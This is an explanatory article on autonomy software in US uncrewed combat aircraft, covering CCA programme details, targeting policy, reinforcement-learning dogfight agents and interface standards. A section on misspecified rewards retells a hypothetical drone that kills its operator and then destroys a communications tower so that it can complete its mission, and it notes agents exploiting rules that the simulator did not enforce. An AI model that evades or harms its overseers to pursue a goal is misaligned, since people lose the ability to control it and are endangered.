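# Autonomy software in uncrewed combat aircraft, its vendors and human control

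## What does the autonomy software in an uncrewed combat aircraft do?

An uncrewed combat aircraft has no one aboard and carries weapons or directly supports air combat, for example by jamming radars or carrying sensors ahead of crewed fighters. The newest models are jets that fly alongside fighters such as the F-22. Humans give them tasks, and onboard software does nearly all of the flying.

Armed drones of the past two decades have relied on remote control. A ground crew flies the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper over a satellite link and directs it for the whole flight. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, the Reaper is a "remotely operated platform" because an operator elsewhere actively controls it. A fighter pilot cannot control a drone this way while flying another aircraft and facing enemy radio jamming, so the pilot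 gives the newer uncrewed aircraft orders rather than steering them. In *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (2024), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston call these aircraft autonomous in the limited sense that they can take part in a complex mission, including combat, without step-by-step instructions.

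A guided missile also flies itself, and some missiles find their targets only after launch, but a missile flies only once. An uncrewed combat aircraft carries missiles and is supposed to return with any it did not fire. Price explains much of this difference. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), the US Air Force intends to buy nearly 28,000 cheap cruise missiles over five years, enough to swamp an enemy's air defences. The Air Force's uncrewed fighters cost up to about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. That is far too much to spend on a single flight, but cheap enough to risk the aircraft where a commander would hesitate to send a pilot.

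Those fighters come from the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is meant to give the Air Force more fighters than it could afford at F-35 prices and to put sensors and missiles into defended airspace without putting more pilots there. The first batch, Increment 1, consists of the General Atomics FQ-42 and the Anduril FQ-44 (YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A as prototypes). When the service awarded production contracts in June 2026, it planned to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The figure of 1,000 began as a rough calculation by Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, who assumed two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*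 (2025). The nearer targets have kept rising from the original 100 aircraft by 2029, which officials were reconsidering in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. By September the current secretary, Troy Meink, wanted at least 500 in service by 2032, DefenseScoop reported. If the fleet is near 150 at the end of the decade, the Air Force will have two or three years to add another 350.

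### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Two separate sets of software fly a CCA. One, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft stable, within its limits and on its commanded path, and handles take-off and landing. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, described it as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. The aircraft maker supplies this software because it depends on that aircraft's wing, engine and control surfaces.

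Mission autonomy turns a task set by a human into manoeuvres, sensor use and coordination with other aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, the squadron working out how to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). He said his unit sees mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat". In early 2026 the unit was treating the software much like a student, checking first whether it could stay in its assigned airspace and keep clear of other aircraft.

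Mission autonomy commands flight autonomy much as a pilot commands a modern fly-by-wire jet. It produces commands such as a heading, a height, a speed or a position to hold relative to another aircraft. Flight autonomy converts each command into movements of the throttle and control surfaces, many times a second, and sends back the aircraft's position, speed and condition. Mission autonomy doesn't have to calculate how far to deflect an aileron, but it must account for roughly what the aircraft can do, so that it doesn't plan a turn the jet cannot make.

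The boundary takes some judgement to draw. Collision avoidance was among the first things Jensen's unit wanted to see from mission autonomy, though it could also be seen as a basic part of safe flight. Shield AI, one of the software vendors, lists rerouting around no-fly zones and avoiding obstacles among the abilities of its mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

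The Air Force split this software into separate programs partly because certifying an aircraft as safe to fly is slow and laborious, which, as CSIS points out, tempts both the government and the manufacturer to freeze the software once they have the certificate. The split lets the tactics change while the certified part stays the same. It also lets the Air Force buy the tactics software from a different company, through a government-owned interface standard called A-GRA.

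The idea of sharing software among different aircraft is older than CCA. In 2003 the Pentagon merged an Air Force project and a Navy project into Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems, or J-UCAS, under its research agency DARPA. Boeing's X-45A and Northrop Grumman's X-47A had already flown, and both companies were to build larger successors that shared a "Common Operating System". The Pentagon cancelled J-UCAS in 2006, before either successor had flown and with the plan for common software unfinished. The Air Force turned to a new bomber, while the Navy kept Northrop Grumman's X-47B and landed it on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Air Force Research Laboratory took up a similar software plan in Skyborg, which the service made a priority programme in 2019. Skyborg was a set of autonomy software for many kinds of aircraft, with no airframe of its own. In 2021 it flew on a Kratos Mako and on a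 General Atomics Avenger, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both drones stayed inside their airspace, followed navigation commands, manoeuvred in coordination and kept within their performance limits. These tasks are far simpler than air combat, but the flights gave CCA a demonstration that the same autonomy software could fly on two companies' aircraft.

### One sortie, from take-off to landing

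This sortie is invented, but the Air Force or its contractors have described many of its steps. Two FQ-44s are to patrol a stretch of sea with one F-22.

Before the flight, human planners mark the patrol area and the airspace to avoid, set the fuel level at which the jets must turn back, and choose what each jet should do if it loses its radio link. Mission autonomy receives these settings as data. At this stage, flight autonomy only checks that the engine, actuators and navigation sensors work.

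An operator at a ground station then orders the take-off. Mission autonomy issues the command to flight autonomy, which opens the throttle, keeps the jet on the centreline, lifts the nose and raises the landing gear. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the same chain, from human to mission software to flight software. Take-off does not strictly require mission autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that General Atomics has used flight autonomy for push-button take-offs and landings of the YFQ-42A. The operator watches the runway and aborts if something is wrong.

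On the way out, mission autonomy plots a route to the meeting point that avoids a block of closed airspace. Flight autonomy holds the heading, height and speed through turbulence. The ground operator sends one change, a new meeting point, and the software replans the route. General Atomics says it did something similar in February 2026, when Collins Aerospace's mission software, Sidekick, carried out a ground operator's commands aboard a YFQ-42A for more than four hours.

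Near the patrol area, the F-22 pilot takes over from ground control. The Air Force calls this pilot the "quarterback", after the American football player who calls the plays. In an October 2026 test described in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026), an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 high-level directives from the cockpit. According to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026), F-22s will be the first crewed aircraft to do this job in service.

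In the invented sortie, the pilot tells both jets to fly thirty kilometres ahead and search to the north. Mission autonomy must now divide the sector between the jets, time their turns so that one radar always points north, and decide whether to use radar at all, since a transmitting radar gives away its position. When mission autonomy commands a turn too tight for a jet carrying two missiles, flight autonomy, as before, flies the tightest turn the aircraft can safely make. The pilot flies the F-22 and watches what the jets' sensors pick up.

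Four aircraft appear on the radar. Mission autonomy tracks them, estimates their type, ranks them by how dangerous they are and puts the result on the pilot's display. The pilot checks this against other information and the rules of engagement, then designates two as targets. Mission autonomy moves one FQ-44 into firing position and keeps the other back to maintain the track, while flight autonomy flies the turns.

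When the pilot gives the order to fire, flight autonomy steadies the uncrewed jet as the missile's weight comes off the wing, and the missile guides itself over the last stretch with its own seeker. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (July 2026), the U.S. Air Force said that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release one. Under that rule, the pilot in this sortie decides which aircraft to attack and whether to release the missile. Software does almost everything else, including building the picture of the situation that the pilot relies on for both decisions.

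When fuel falls to the limit set by the planners, mission autonomy alerts the pilot, who sends the jets home. Mission autonomy plans the route back, the ground operator resumes control, and flight autonomy lands each aircraft. The people involved then review the recordings. Jensen would like to ask a large language model what the autonomy did at a given moment and why, but that tool was still in development in March 2026.

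### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, so changing one order in that sortie would put the FQ-44 in a different legal category. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

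The semi-autonomous category allows a good deal of automation. The software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, and time the shot. The Air Force's July statement appears stricter, because it reserves weapon release for a human.

A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, not a type of aircraft. If the pilot orders an attack on two of the four aircraft on the display, the FQ-44 is a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the pilot orders it to shoot down any fighter of a certain model that enters the patrol area over the next hour, the software selects the targets and the system is autonomous. The jet, the missiles and most of the code could be identical in both cases. Allen and Goldston thought in 2024 that moving a CCA from one category to the other might take only a fairly minor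 software update, though getting the change approved would be a much bigger undertaking.

The policy also defines an *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system, in which a person can stop an attack, but the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. For example, if software chooses a shot and a pilot has thirty seconds to cancel it, the weapon is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even though the pilot is supervising it.

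Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous, including those whose seekers find the target only after launch, because the operator selects the target and fires so that it is probably the only one in the seeker's field of search when the seeker switches on. The policy calls for tactics and procedures that maximise that probability, but it does not require certainty. Militaries have accepted this uncertainty since heat-seeking missiles arrived in the 1950s.

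The two main definitions can overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if the department *intends* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Read literally, both definitions would cover a CCA whose software could choose targets but whose operators had orders never to use that ability.

"Semi-autonomous" also has a looser meaning, which official statements about CCA often use. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, from February 2026, announced that two software vendors had begun "semi-autonomous flight testing". There the word describes how the aircraft flies, with software carrying out a human's commands, and not who selects targets. An aircraft could take off, patrol for six hours and land without human commands, and still be a semi-autonomous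 weapon system because it fires only at targets a pilot has selected. A crewed bomber can also carry an autonomous weapon, such as a munition that, once dropped, hunts for any radar of a given type.

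## How is software taught to fight in the air?

Mission autonomy has to choose a heading, a speed and a moment to shoot while an opponent does the same. Engineers can write rules for these choices, train a program to copy a pilot, or let it practise in a simulator and score the results. They often combine these methods. Nearly all the training happens in simulation, because flying real jets is expensive and combat data is scarce and often secret.

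### Rules written by hand

In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the US Air Force test pilot Gregory Search traces automatic flight back to a 1912 autopilot from the Sperry Corporation. The autopilot measured the aircraft's heading and attitude and moved the elevator and rudder to correct any error. Many controllers still work this way, with extra terms for how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing. An F-16 system called Death Claw used such a controller to fly gun runs automatically. It had some success against ground targets but was never practical against other aircraft.

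Training software to fight another aircraft also takes rules for how the opponent behaves. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple set for the enemy aircraft in its simulator. Each enemy turns towards the nearest opponent and becomes more likely to fire as its nose comes closer to the target. It occasionally flees at random, so that two aircraft don't circle each other for the whole fight.

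Software with more than a handful of rules needs a way to choose which one applies. A behaviour tree arranges the rules in branches with priorities, and the program runs through the tree repeatedly during the flight. If a collision is near, the aircraft avoids it; if a missile is coming, it defends; if fuel is low, it goes home. It patrols or attacks only if none of these applies. The Brazilian Air Force's combat simulator controls its aircraft with a behaviour tree, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026). When an aircraft does something odd, an engineer can find the branch responsible. But somebody has to think of each situation in advance, and an opponent who works out the rules can exploit them.

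### Copying a pilot

Some skills are easier to demonstrate than to write down. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, engineers record what an expert saw and did, then train a neural network to produce the same action from the same inputs.

Dantas and colleagues tried this with 30 simulator flights by one Brazilian Air Force pilot. The manoeuvre was a pop-up attack, in which an F-16 approaches low, climbs, rolls and dives on a ground target. The networks had to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands, and the researchers kept back 30% of the flights for testing. The best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's commands when it had 16 inputs, including speeds and accelerations, but only 67% when it had just the seven quantities that can be read directly from instruments.

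That network had a memory covering five moments of flight. A network without memory did much worse, falling from 73% to 32% when it lost the extra inputs. This makes sense, since a network with memory can partly work out the aircraft's speed from its earlier positions. The researchers also used a second kind of network to generate additional flights. These raised the memoryless network's score to 46% when it had seven inputs, but made every network worse when all 16 inputs were available.

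The scores measure agreement with recordings. Flying the aircraft would be a harder test, because a small error would take the clone slightly off the pilot's path and into a situation for which it has no example, where its next command is likely to be a little worse. All 30 flights also started from the same point, while a wingman would need examples from many starting points and of many opponents.

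### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator and a way to score results, but no examples of the right action. At each step *t*, the software, called an agent, receives the state *s*ₜ, which in a dogfight includes the positions, speeds and attitudes of both aircraft. It chooses an action *a*ₜ, such as a movement of the stick and throttle. The simulator works out what happens, then returns a number called the reward, *r*ₜ, and the next state. After millions or billions of steps, the agent more often chooses actions that lead to high rewards.

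Training aims to maximise the expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The policy, π, is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The sum adds the rewards *r*ₜ from step 0 to the last step, *T*. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. 𝔼 is the average over many fights flown with that policy, since chance and the opponent make each fight different. *J*(π) is the policy's overall score.

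The discount has a large effect when decisions come quickly. At 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward one second away keeps 61% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. An agent trained this way has almost no reason to set up a shot whose reward is ten seconds away.

Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) at Turkish Aerospace wanted software that could show student pilots how to fly a loop, a barrel roll and an Immelmann turn (a half-loop followed by a half-roll). In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, they used one flight by a test pilot to set the target roll, heading, climb angle and speed at each moment. They rewarded the agent more the closer it stayed to those targets and penalised it for jerky controls. It learned all three manoeuvres on a simulated F-16 and on the company's Hürjet trainer, and the team reports similar success with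 27 other trajectories.

The paper reports that test pilots helped evaluate the agent and that it can match a professional's flying, but it gives no scores from the pilots. Its plots of the flown path against the target path are better evidence. Some of the agent's skill was narrow, because its barrel roll became distorted if it began at an altitude the agent had not practised. Flying a loop also doesn't require the agent to respond to an opponent.

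Useful rewards become rare when the software trains against an opponent. Early in training, it may never get its gun on the other aircraft in a simulated dogfight, so it has no rewards to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards for intermediate steps, such as pointing the nose closer to the target. This practice, called reward shaping, speeds up training and lets pilots contribute what they know, but each added reward may also encourage the wrong behavior.

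### When the score is wrong

Suppose a designer gives an agent 10 points for each close firing pass and takes away 100 for a collision. One kind of pass carries a 0.5% risk of collision, which lowers its average score by 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points, to 9.5. If the agent scores nothing by staying away, it will make that pass every time. Over 100 passes, the chance of at least one collision is about 39%.

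No air force would want its pilots to fly like that in training, but it is the best policy for this reward. Researchers call the reward misspecified because it doesn't capture what the designer cares about. A penalty above 2,000 points would stop the agent from making the pass, but it would also rule out every other 10-point pass with a risk of 0.5% or more, including some that a commander might order in a war. The right penalty depends on how much the aircraft is worth compared with the shot, which reinforcement learning can't determine.

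Selmonaj and colleagues taught simulated aircraft to escape from an enemy. Their basic reward contained only penalties: 2 points for being shot down, 2 for shooting down a friend and 5 for leaving the permitted area. To encourage escape, they then tried adding 0.1 points for every step an aircraft spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy. But 20 such steps cancel out the penalty for being shot down, and an episode could last 300 steps. Aircraft trained with the bonus survived for less time. When the bonus also required high speed, aircraft left the permitted area more often.

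When the researchers penalised the victim of friendly fire as well as the shooter, friendly kills fell, but the aircraft became more cautious in general and more fights ended in a draw. The researchers went back to the original reward.

The best-known story about a misspecified reward in a military drone is hypothetical. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that killed its operator because the operator kept it from completing its mission. After programmers made it lose points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders, according to IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission*. Hamilton soon said he "mis-spoke". In a clarification quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an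 AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, he said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that "we've never run that experiment". *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) reported that Hamilton still thought the scenario possible.

The logic is sound up to a point, since penalizing one way of avoiding orders leaves the other ways open. But an agent can learn to attack a tower only if someone builds a simulator that contains a tower, lets the agent destroy it and then stops the orders from arriving.

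### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Reinforcement learning became famous among fighter pilots in August 2020, when software beat one of them 5–0 in a simulator. The contest was the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which explored whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams, ranging from big defence contractors to a four-person firm, had less than a year to prepare. DARPA wanted more developers for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which later put such software into a real jet, the X-62A.

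Each fight set one simulated F-16 against another, with guns as the only weapon and no simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so an aircraft did damage five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500. A fight lasted at most five minutes, and any aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost.

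These details come from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry. The simulator described in the paper gave each agent better information than any fighter pilot has ever had: its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor errors.

The winner was Falco, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems. It trained for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, fighting a league of 102 other agents with different rewards and styles of flying, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. In the final it met an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won 5–0, and Banger never fired a shot. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine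 Symbiosis* (2020) credits the win to aggressive and precise manoeuvres that Banger couldn't match.

According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Falco usually turned straight at its enemy, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment. Against other agents, this produced 213 kills and 16 deaths. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks, requiring pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and barring gunshots from too far forward of the target. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Aviation Week reports that both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said that years of obeying the rules had built habits the software could exploit.

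Lockheed Martin's agent also attacked head-on, and its published reward explains why. Two of its skills earned points for aiming at the opponent from any direction and for keeping it in the gun cone, and lost points for being in the opponent's gun cone and for flying too low. The reward had no penalty for near misses, so the agent had less reason for caution than the invented agent, which lost 100 points for a collision.

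This is plainly a misspecified reward when a pilot is aboard. For an uncrewed jet in a war, however, Banger said, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". That might be a good trade for a cheap aircraft but a poor one for a $30 million CCA that the Air Force hopes to fly again.

The contest favoured the software in other ways. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft move, while Falco wasn't limited by forces that would exhaust a human. But Banger, unlike the agents, could learn during the event. In the fifth fight Banger dived towards the 1,000-foot floor to exploit a weakness from earlier trials. Heron's agents had hit the floor in almost half their defensive fights in those trials, but Heron had since trained them to avoid it. The trials are good evidence that reinforcement learning can out-aim and out-turn an expert when it is given the exact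 position of everything, but they didn't test whether it could find an enemy.

### Choosing among trained skills

Lockheed Martin's agent finished second and also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. The agent was a hierarchy of networks in which several each learned a way of fighting and another, the policy selector, learned when to use each one.

Pope and colleagues trained three skills. One tries to get behind the opponent and hold a position the opponent can't shake. An "aggressive shooter" prefers close shots, which do the most damage but can leave it open to a counterattack. A "conservative shooter" tries to keep the enemy in its gun cone at any range, even if each second scores little. The skills took up to a month to train. The researchers then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week.

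Each skill moves the controls 50 times a second, while the selector chooses among the skills ten times a second. Both discount future rewards by the same factor per step (γ = 0.99), so a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its value for the selector but less than 1% for the skills. The selector therefore has more incentive to accept a poor position now in return for a better one later.

The agent first practised against easy scripted opponents. As it improved, it faced about 30 different opponents plus copies of itself, and fought more often against those that still beat it. In 300 test fights against three of the team's own agents, the final version won 191 and lost 57. The first version had won 157 and lost 105.

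The team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. Over thousands of steps these differences grew, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The researchers fixed this by cutting the state values to six decimal places and the actions to two. The finding complicates the testing of combat aircraft, because results from a laboratory computer might not carry over to the computer in the jet.

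A hierarchy can also direct several aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues trained separate fight and escape skills, then added a "commander" that orders each aircraft to escape or to attack one of two nearby enemies. In 1,000 simulated three-against-three fights, the best version won 63.7%, lost 16.2% and drew the rest. The win rate fell to 53.5% when the commander could only choose between attack and escape, and aircraft always attacked the nearest enemy. It was 48.2% when the commander could see and choose among three enemies, perhaps because the larger set of choices was harder to learn.

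The 63.7% result came against enemies that had no commander and chose at random, fighting about three-quarters of the time. The aircraft flew at a constant altitude and had the positions of all the others. The study shows that choosing targets adds something to good flying, but it gives little evidence of how the commander would do against a competent enemy leader.

### Beyond visual range

AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, but most modern air combat takes place at distances where the pilots never see each other. DARPA started with dogfights partly because they are what Tim Grayson, then a DARPA office director, called "a closed-world problem". They involve few aircraft, have known rules and produce a quick result, whereas long-range combat has none of these advantages.

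The first difficulty is knowing where the enemy is. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, infrared cameras can lose an aircraft against the sky, and warning receivers can report threats that aren't there. If jamming blocks GPS, a jet's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. Search points out that even the agents aboard the X-62A avoided these problems, because they received the adversary's data directly. That data is a list of fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors can produce megabits every second. Somebody has to decide how to reduce the sensor data before an agent receives it. An enemy will also try to distort that data.

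The next problem is the delay between a decision and its reward. If a missile takes a minute to reach its target and the agent makes ten decisions a second, then at γ = 0.99 the reward for a hit is discounted to about 0.2% of its value at the decision to fire. The agent also has to learn which of the 600 decisions helped. Designers can raise γ or have the agent make fewer decisions. Dantas and colleagues did the latter in their simulation of long-range combat, where the agent picks a heading and speed and holds them for about five seconds. A minute then contains only 12 decisions, and at the same γ the reward keeps 89% of its value. Their agent leaves aircraft handling to other software, much as mission autonomy leaves it to flight autonomy in a CCA.

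Each aircraft added to a team multiplies the number of possible combinations of actions. In the simulator that Selmonaj and colleagues built, the better-armed aircraft has 468 possible actions at each step, from its combinations of 13 turns, nine speeds and two weapons. Three such aircraft have more than 100 million combinations. Training a team also requires working out which aircraft deserve credit for a win.

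Dantas and colleagues replaced one part of their behaviour tree, the part that conducts an attack, with a learned policy. The hand-written branches for avoiding collisions, reacting to threats and returning home stayed unchanged and could take over from the policy. Runtime assurance, which puts a simple, verified monitor over complex software, is based on a similar idea. Two simulated F-16s, each with radar and six missiles, faced two opponents head-on, starting 20 to 60 nautical miles apart.

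The reward measured the whole team's position. For each pair of opposing aircraft, the score was highest when the team's aircraft pointed at an enemy that was pointing directly away, zero when the two were nose to nose, and negative when the enemy had the advantage. A second term rewarded greater speed from a good angle. The researchers compared four learning algorithms, training each five times. The best, proximal policy optimisation, took six to seven hours per run. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although nobody had programmed the aircraft to cooperate.

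The pilots' recognition is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. The paper reports rewards and the length of fights but no win rate. The opponents followed fixed rules, and all the aircraft stayed at one altitude. Researchers also disagree about whether team rewards work best. Dantas and colleagues found in informal tests that aircraft with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Selmonaj and colleagues found the opposite in a more careful comparison of three schemes, where giving each aircraft half of its teammates' rewards produced the worst results. The agile, well-armed aircraft did better, but the slower type learned less, apparently because it could collect points for its teammates' work. The results may differ because the Brazilian team's reward depends on where every aircraft points at every moment, which makes it harder for one aircraft to rely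 on the others.

DARPA is trying to solve these problems through a program called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, or AIR. The agency asked for proposals in November 2022, planning an 18-month phase and then a 30-month one, with $30 million and $40 million in awards, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022). DARPA's *AIR* page lists "previously avoided" problems: real sensors, larger fights, changing conditions, and predictions that allow for uncertainty and deception. The goal is software that can fight in teams beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft.

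Half of the programme is about building better simulators. An agent that needs billions of examples needs a fast simulator, but detailed models of radars and jammers run slowly. If engineers simplify a radar model too much, the agent learns to exploit flaws that the real radar doesn't have. AIR therefore pays for models that are fast, include their own uncertainty and improve as flight data comes in. BAE Systems won a $4 million contract for the first phase in 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024). The company is using machine learning to model sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons, according to Design & Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*.

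The other half develops the agents that make tactical decisions in real time. Northrop Grumman has a $28.9 million contract to build an air combat capability that works with existing sensors and weapons, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Northrop Books DARPA Contract to Build AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy Capabilities*. Systems & Technology Research, a Massachusetts company, received an $11.4 million order to continue its work on battle management and combining sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence*.

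DARPA (2026) announced that by July 2026 an AI agent was flying one of the F-16s that will serve as AIR's test aircraft, with a pilot aboard who could take back control by flipping a switch. The programme plans to move from one aircraft to several over the following one to two years, according to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. Learned software therefore has the least public evidence behind it in the part of air combat that matters most to CCA.

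### What the vendors have disclosed

Lockheed Martin's account of its AlphaDogfight agent is unusually detailed, giving the reward formulas, the size of the networks, the training time and even the results of versions that the team rejected. But the agent was a 2020 competition entry, not a product for CCA. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco trains against a league of opponents using model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without trying to predict what the other aircraft will do, but he did not give the reward formulas.

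Shield AI bought Heron in 2021 and now sells mission autonomy for CCA. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) also lists Shield AI, EpiSci and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works among the industry partners in ACE. Shield AI therefore has people and experience from the best-known work on learned dogfighting. These links do not show how much of its CCA software is learned, or whether any learned part chooses tactics.

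Buyers can't tell from the abilities a vendor advertises which method its software uses. An ordinary path-finding algorithm can steer around a no-fly zone, and a behaviour tree could carry out a ground operator's commands as Sidekick did. Buyers need to know the method to decide how to test the software. Engineers can check a behaviour tree branch by branch. But each of Lockheed Martin's three dogfighting skills was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons, and the only practical way to find out what it would do was to fly it against an opponent.

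## How can one company's software run on another company's aircraft?

A vendor's software may have to control a jet that another company built. Without a common interface, engineers would have to connect every program to every aircraft separately. The U.S. Air Force gave mission autonomy contracts to six companies in June 2026, and Increment 1 has two aircraft designs, so there are 12 possible pairs. With a common interface, each company adapts its own product once, for a total of eight adaptations. A third aircraft design would add one adaptation instead of six.

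A-GRA is that common interface. But the saving depends on the assumption that software that fits the interface will also behave properly on every aircraft that fits it, and there are good engineering reasons to doubt this.

### What A-GRA contains

A technical standard usually specifies one thing, such as the shape of a plug or the format of a message. A reference architecture covers a whole class of systems, listing their parts, defining what each part does and naming the standards that connect them. In a briefing on a sister architecture for older aircraft, the U.S. Air Force (2024) stressed that the architecture was "not another open standard" but a way of combining existing ones. Officials use these terms loosely, however. For example, Liu and Noble (2026), in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board*, call A-GRA a "platform agnostic messaging standard".

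A consortium that included the Air Force developed the A-GRA framework, but the government owns it. The framework has existed since at least 2024, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*. The Air Force opened it to the public in July 2026, according to its announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. Colonel David Liu leads the Air Force group that maintains A-GRA, and Benjamin Noble is its chief engineer.

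A-GRA has to connect mission autonomy to flight autonomy, to the operator's command system and to mission systems such as the radar. An interface control document defines what can pass across these connections. A test harness feeds messages to a vendor's software and checks its replies, so the vendor can find many mistakes without an aircraft. The reference implementation, A-GRI, is working software that shows one way to meet the standard. General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger has switched between Shield AI's Hivemind and a government-owned program that complies with A-GRA, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026).

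The consortium also made a software development kit that vendors use to build particular behaviours, according to Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The article doesn't list the kit's contents, but such kits normally include ready-made code for sending and receiving the standard messages, so each vendor doesn't have to write its own and risk introducing errors.

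Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker builds the flight autonomy and the software vendor builds the mission autonomy, both of which comply with A-GRA. The aircraft maker then integrates the vendor's software into the jet. Anduril and General Atomics make aircraft and are also in the six-company pool for mission autonomy, so each may have the awkward job of making a rival's product work well on its own aircraft.

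The Navy tried a different arrangement on the BQM-177A, a target drone from Kratos. Shield AI supplied the mission autonomy and, as lead integrator, oversaw changes to the aircraft, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). That removes the rivalry, but a competitor that later replaced the software vendor would also have to take over its integration role.

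### The message standards underneath

The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) defines the messages that machines use to send each other mission-level orders and reports. It began as a project for commanding uncrewed aircraft. Liu and Noble list the B-21 bomber, the F-35, the U-2 spy plane and CCA among the aircraft now adopting it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) is built around a schema, a file that defines each message and its fields. A computer can use the schema to check that a patrol order has all its required parts, but not whether the patrol is sensible. The standard does not specify the hardware, operating system, encoding or means of transmission, and each programme adopts only the messages it needs.

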